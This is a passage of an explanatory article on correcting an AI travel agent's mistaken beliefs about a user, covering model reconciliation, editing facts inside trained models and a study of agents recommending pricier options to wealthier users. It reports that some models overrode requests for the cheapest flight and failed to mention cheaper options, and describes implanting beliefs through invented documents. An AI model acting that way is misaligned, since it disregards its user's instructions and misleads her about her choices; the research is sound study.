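Innes and colleagues tested this on ten randomly generated problems with 21 variables each, only two of which the agent knew about at first. After 3,000 rounds of experience and advice, they measured how far the agent's expected reward fell short of the best possible. Rewards could range from 0 to 50. On the problem where the agent did best, the shortfall was 0.34, compared with 1.85 for an agent that never added anything to its model and 0.08 for one that knew all 21 variables from the start. On the problem where it did worst,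 the shortfalls were 0.97, 3.05 and 0.03, in the same order.

But learning about new options took time. On the best problem, the agent's total reward over training was less than 1% higher than that of the agent that added nothing. More frequent advice reduced the total reward, partly because the agent lost a turn whenever the expert spoke. With an expert who interrupted at almost every mistake, the total was about 30% lower.

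A language model agent already knows what a guesthouse is, so the traveller can usually skip the lessons. But she should decide whether to name one guesthouse or the whole category. If she names only the guesthouse with room A, the agent may book it this time but still search only for hotels on her next trip. The expert in the experiment was always truthful and competent, but a friend's recommendation may be out of date, so the agent should check that the guesthouse exists and has a room.

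### Reconciling two models of the task

The traveller may not know which piece of information the agent lacks. Researchers in robotics and planning have studied a related problem, model reconciliation, in which a person and a machine have different models of the same task. A model here includes the possible actions, their effects and costs, and the starting situation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) gives the example of a robot that must tuck in its arms and crouch before it moves. Someone who doesn't know this will find its plan strange.

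The robot explains itself by looking for the smallest set of changes to the person's model that would make its plan the best one. If *M*_P is the person's model, *π* the plan and *ε* a set of changes, it looks for

the smallest *ε* such that *π* is optimal in *M*_P + *ε*.

This corrects the person, and it usually assumes that the robot's model is right. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states that assumption. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) notes that an explanation may also reveal a mistake in the robot's model, which is what the traveller needs. She can reverse the method by starting from the room she would have chosen and looking for the smallest change to the agent's model that would make the agent choose that room too.

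Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that she wants a hotel, won't walk more than a kilometre and needs parking. Room A is in a guesthouse 1.4 kilometres away and has parking. She will get it if she corrects both of the first two assumptions, but not if she corrects only one. The smallest correction leaves the parking mistake in place because that mistake doesn't affect this booking. It may well affect a booking in the next city, so once she has found the agent's mistakes, she should correct all of them.

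Finding them requires a conversation, since the traveller and the agent don't have each other's models. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) proposes a dialogue for cases where the robot doesn't know the person's model, but assumes that the person's model approximates the robot's. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that a person may not realise that the robot doesn't know about some object or action. The traveller could ask, "What would have to be different for you to recommend room A?" The agent's answer might be wrong, but she can test it by making the change.

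### Changing facts inside a trained model

A traveller can't change what a model learned in training, but the model's developer can by altering its parameters. A booking site can do the same if it runs a downloadable model.

It is difficult to make the change affect related questions. Suppose the Grand used to be quiet and now has a nightclub next door. After an edit, the model might correctly answer that the Grand is noisy but still recommend it to a light sleeper. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) tested three established methods that locate and alter the parameters involved in recalling a fact, using realistic changes such as a company getting a new chief executive. The edited model gave the new answer in 90% to 97% of cases when asked about the fact directly, but was right only 3% to 4% of the time when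 a question required the fact as one step towards something else. If the model reasoned before answering, even its direct recall of the new fact fell to between 5% and 18%.

Gao and colleagues then put each new fact into a short background story and trained the model on questions that it could answer only by combining the fact with information it had already learned. They included the story only some of the time during training. This method raised accuracy on the multi-step questions to about 94%, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning.

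Implausible facts were harder to change. With facts such as Swedish being the official language of Japan, accuracy on multi-step questions fell from 89% to 44% when the model reasoned first. In one case, it recalled the new fact, described it as fictional and went back to the old one. Training on examples of reasoning as well as answers raised accuracy from 44% to 83%. Slocum and colleagues found that training a model on thousands of invented documents usually produced beliefs that carried over to related tasks and survived argument, except when they contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The opening of a new nightclub doesn't contradict basic knowledge, so a model should accept it more easily.

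Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, use a newer kind of model that looks up part of its knowledge in a table of short word sequences. Their method changes only the table. It generates several phrasings of a fact and works out how the table's contribution would have to change for each one. It then chooses changes *u*_j to the table's entries that minimise

‖*AU* − *B*‖² + Σ *λ*_j ‖*u*_j‖².

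The matrix *U* contains these changes, *A* records which entries each phrasing uses, and *B* contains the changes each phrasing needs. The second term penalises large changes, and *λ*_j is higher for short or common word sequences because many unrelated sentences contain them.

After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 97.0% of reworded questions, compared with 67.1% for the best rival method. With written reasoning, its accuracy on multi-step questions was nearly three times that of the best rival. Its score on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 86.8% to 85.2%. However, the technique works only on models built with such a table. For information that can change every month, such as hotel noise, a source the agent looks up is still easier to keep correct.

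### A true fact that shouldn't affect the choice

Sometimes the agent has correct information but uses it badly. *Et Tu, Brute?* examined whether agents recommend more expensive options to people who seem richer. Its researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each combination appeared once, so half of the well-off users had hourly or entry-level jobs.

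Thirteen models chose from 200 flights, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science. The prices never changed, and nobody asked the models to consider wealth. In different versions, users asked for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable or one under $200. In each of about 325,000 runs, the model recommended five options. The researchers compared the average price of the options recommended to the 16 well-off users with the average for the 16 poorer ones.

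Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to well-off users than to poorer ones in every category where the results were reliable. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. For doctoral programmes, the largest reliable gap was about $3,800 a year. On average, flights recommended to well-off users were $85 more expensive than those recommended without any personal information, while flights recommended to poorer users were $51 cheaper.

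The table shows the flight gap for five of the models. A negative number means that the well-off users got cheaper recommendations.

| Model | Whole profile | Financial data hidden | Employment data hidden | Only two emails | Whole inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $248 | $59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $175 | $91 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $68 | $23 |
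| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $149 | $41 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $25 | $13 | $5 |

GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of runs with the whole profile but barely changed its recommendations. An agent can therefore have a user's financial information without acting on it.

In the email versions, the agent had no profile and had to learn about the user from an inbox of ten messages. The subject lines were the same for everyone, but the email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned capital gains of $847,000 in one inbox and wages of $31,400 in the other. When the agent saw only the subject lines, no model had a significant gap. When it saw the whole inbox, the average flight gap was about a third as large as with the profile. Several models had a much larger gap when they could open only two emails. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the two financial emails first in 97% of those runs,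 so it had little information about the user beyond their finances.

This shows that agents will take a fact from an email about taxes and use it to choose a flight. It doesn't show that they can deduce wealth from subtle clues, because the financial emails were quite explicit and the other emails were balanced between the two groups.

### Hiding information from the agent

Hiding the financial data almost eliminated the flight gap. For GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was $92 to $198 with the data visible and −$1 to $17 with it hidden. Across all 13 models, the gap with the data hidden ranged from −$11 to $17.

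The design of the experiment made this result almost inevitable. Every well-off user had a poorer counterpart who matched them in the other four respects. Once the researchers hid the financial data, the two looked identical to the agent, so any remaining gap had to come from chance. Hiding only the financial data would probably protect real users less, because an agent could guess their income from their jobs. An executive, for example, usually earns more than a shift worker.

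Hiding other data often widened the gaps. Without employment data, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month, and the flight gap grew in 12 of the 13 models. The researchers suggest that the models relied more on the financial information that remained. The unusual mix of users may explain part of this, because a low-paid job could make a wealthy user seem less wealthy, and hiding the job removed that effect. Hiding the jobs of real people might not widen the gap as much, since their jobs and finances usually match.

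A firm price limit worked better than a general request. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is partly because the cheapest flight cost $91, so if an agent obeys the limit, its average recommended prices can't differ by more than $109. This is also why a limit is useful, since it restricts what the agent can do with the information, whatever its source.

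### Would users want this?

A natural defence is that the agents were being helpful. Someone with plenty of money may want a more comfortable seat, someone short of money may be grateful for a cheap one, and a good human assistant would take this into account without being told. *Et Tu, Brute?* accepts that a price gap alone doesn't show whether users are worse off, and it didn't measure how satisfied they would have been.

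The defence doesn't work when the user has asked for the cheapest flight, because the user's salary should make no difference to which flight that is. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to well-off users and $128 to poorer ones. Having to list five flights raises both averages but doesn't explain the difference between them. Models that recommended a more expensive flight usually didn't mention that a cheaper one was available.

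The gap for the same request was only $21 with GPT-5 and $20 with Claude Opus 4.8. These models mostly did what the user asked, so much of their overall gap seems to come from requests that left room for judgement. The strongest evidence that an agent overrode a clear instruction therefore comes from one fairly old model.

The researchers also argue that using a pension email to choose a flight goes against what the user expected when she shared it, even if she likes the flight. This seems right if she connected her inbox so that the agent could sort her messages, but less convincing if she wanted the agent to get to know her. The agent could settle the matter by asking her, or by showing her the cheapest flight beside the comfortable one and stating the difference in price.

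### Why a corrected belief can come back

Deleting a fact may not help if the agent can work it out again from other information. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the traveller prefers hotels. The note on her memory page multiplies those odds by four, and so do the receipts in her inbox from four stays at the Grand. If the agent treats these as separate evidence, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. Deleting the note lowers them to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the agent leaves out guesthouses whenever it is at least 75% sure she prefers hotels, it will still leave them out. It might also read the receipts and write the same note again.

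It would be better to replace the note with a clear statement that she likes guesthouses. If the agent thinks someone who doesn't prefer hotels is 20 times as likely to write this as someone who does, the odds that she prefers hotels become 4 to 20, or about 17%. The agent still has the receipts, but her statement outweighs them, so it includes guesthouses.

She can't do this with a true fact that shouldn't matter, such as her income, because she would have to lie. She could tell the agent to ignore her income, but *Et Tu, Brute?* didn't test such an instruction. She could also set a price limit, or use a separate agent that has no access to her email, though that agent would also miss useful details, such as the time her train arrives.

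### Checking that a correction worked

A developer who edits a model usually checks whether it gives the new answer, uses the new fact in related questions, and keeps its other answers the same. The traveller can check the same things. Before she starts, she should save a copy of her memory page and run a few requests to see what the agent does now.

| Step | Example | Result she hopes for |
|---|---|---|
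| Correct one item | Replace "usually stays in hotels" with "happy in hotels or guesthouses" | The new note appears and the old one no longer applies |
| Repeat the original request | Ask again for a quiet room near the conference centre | The search includes guesthouses |
| Try related requests | Ask for a weekend by the sea, or for somewhere to stay with friends | These searches also include guesthouses |
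| Check everything else | Compare the memory page with the saved copy, and ask for a restaurant | Her nut allergy is still there, and the agent still takes it into account |

She should change one thing at a time and start a new conversation for each request, as when she tests a shortlist. If none of five searches included guesthouses before the correction and all five did afterwards, she can be fairly confident that the correction worked, because chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

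Related requests are a good test only if the correction doesn't contain the answer. *PropMEND* (2025) found that in a widely used set of tests for edited models, 31.9% of the answers to related questions appeared word for word in the edit, so a model could get those questions right by copying. If the traveller tells the agent about the guesthouse with room A and then asks for a guesthouse in the same city, the agent can repeat the name. Asking about another city is a better test of whether the agent now looks for guesthouses.

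If the original request still returns only hotels, she should keep the corrected note and look for another cause, such as the booking site's instructions. If the related requests work, the cause is more likely to be specific to the original search, such as a distance limit or a guesthouse page that doesn't load.
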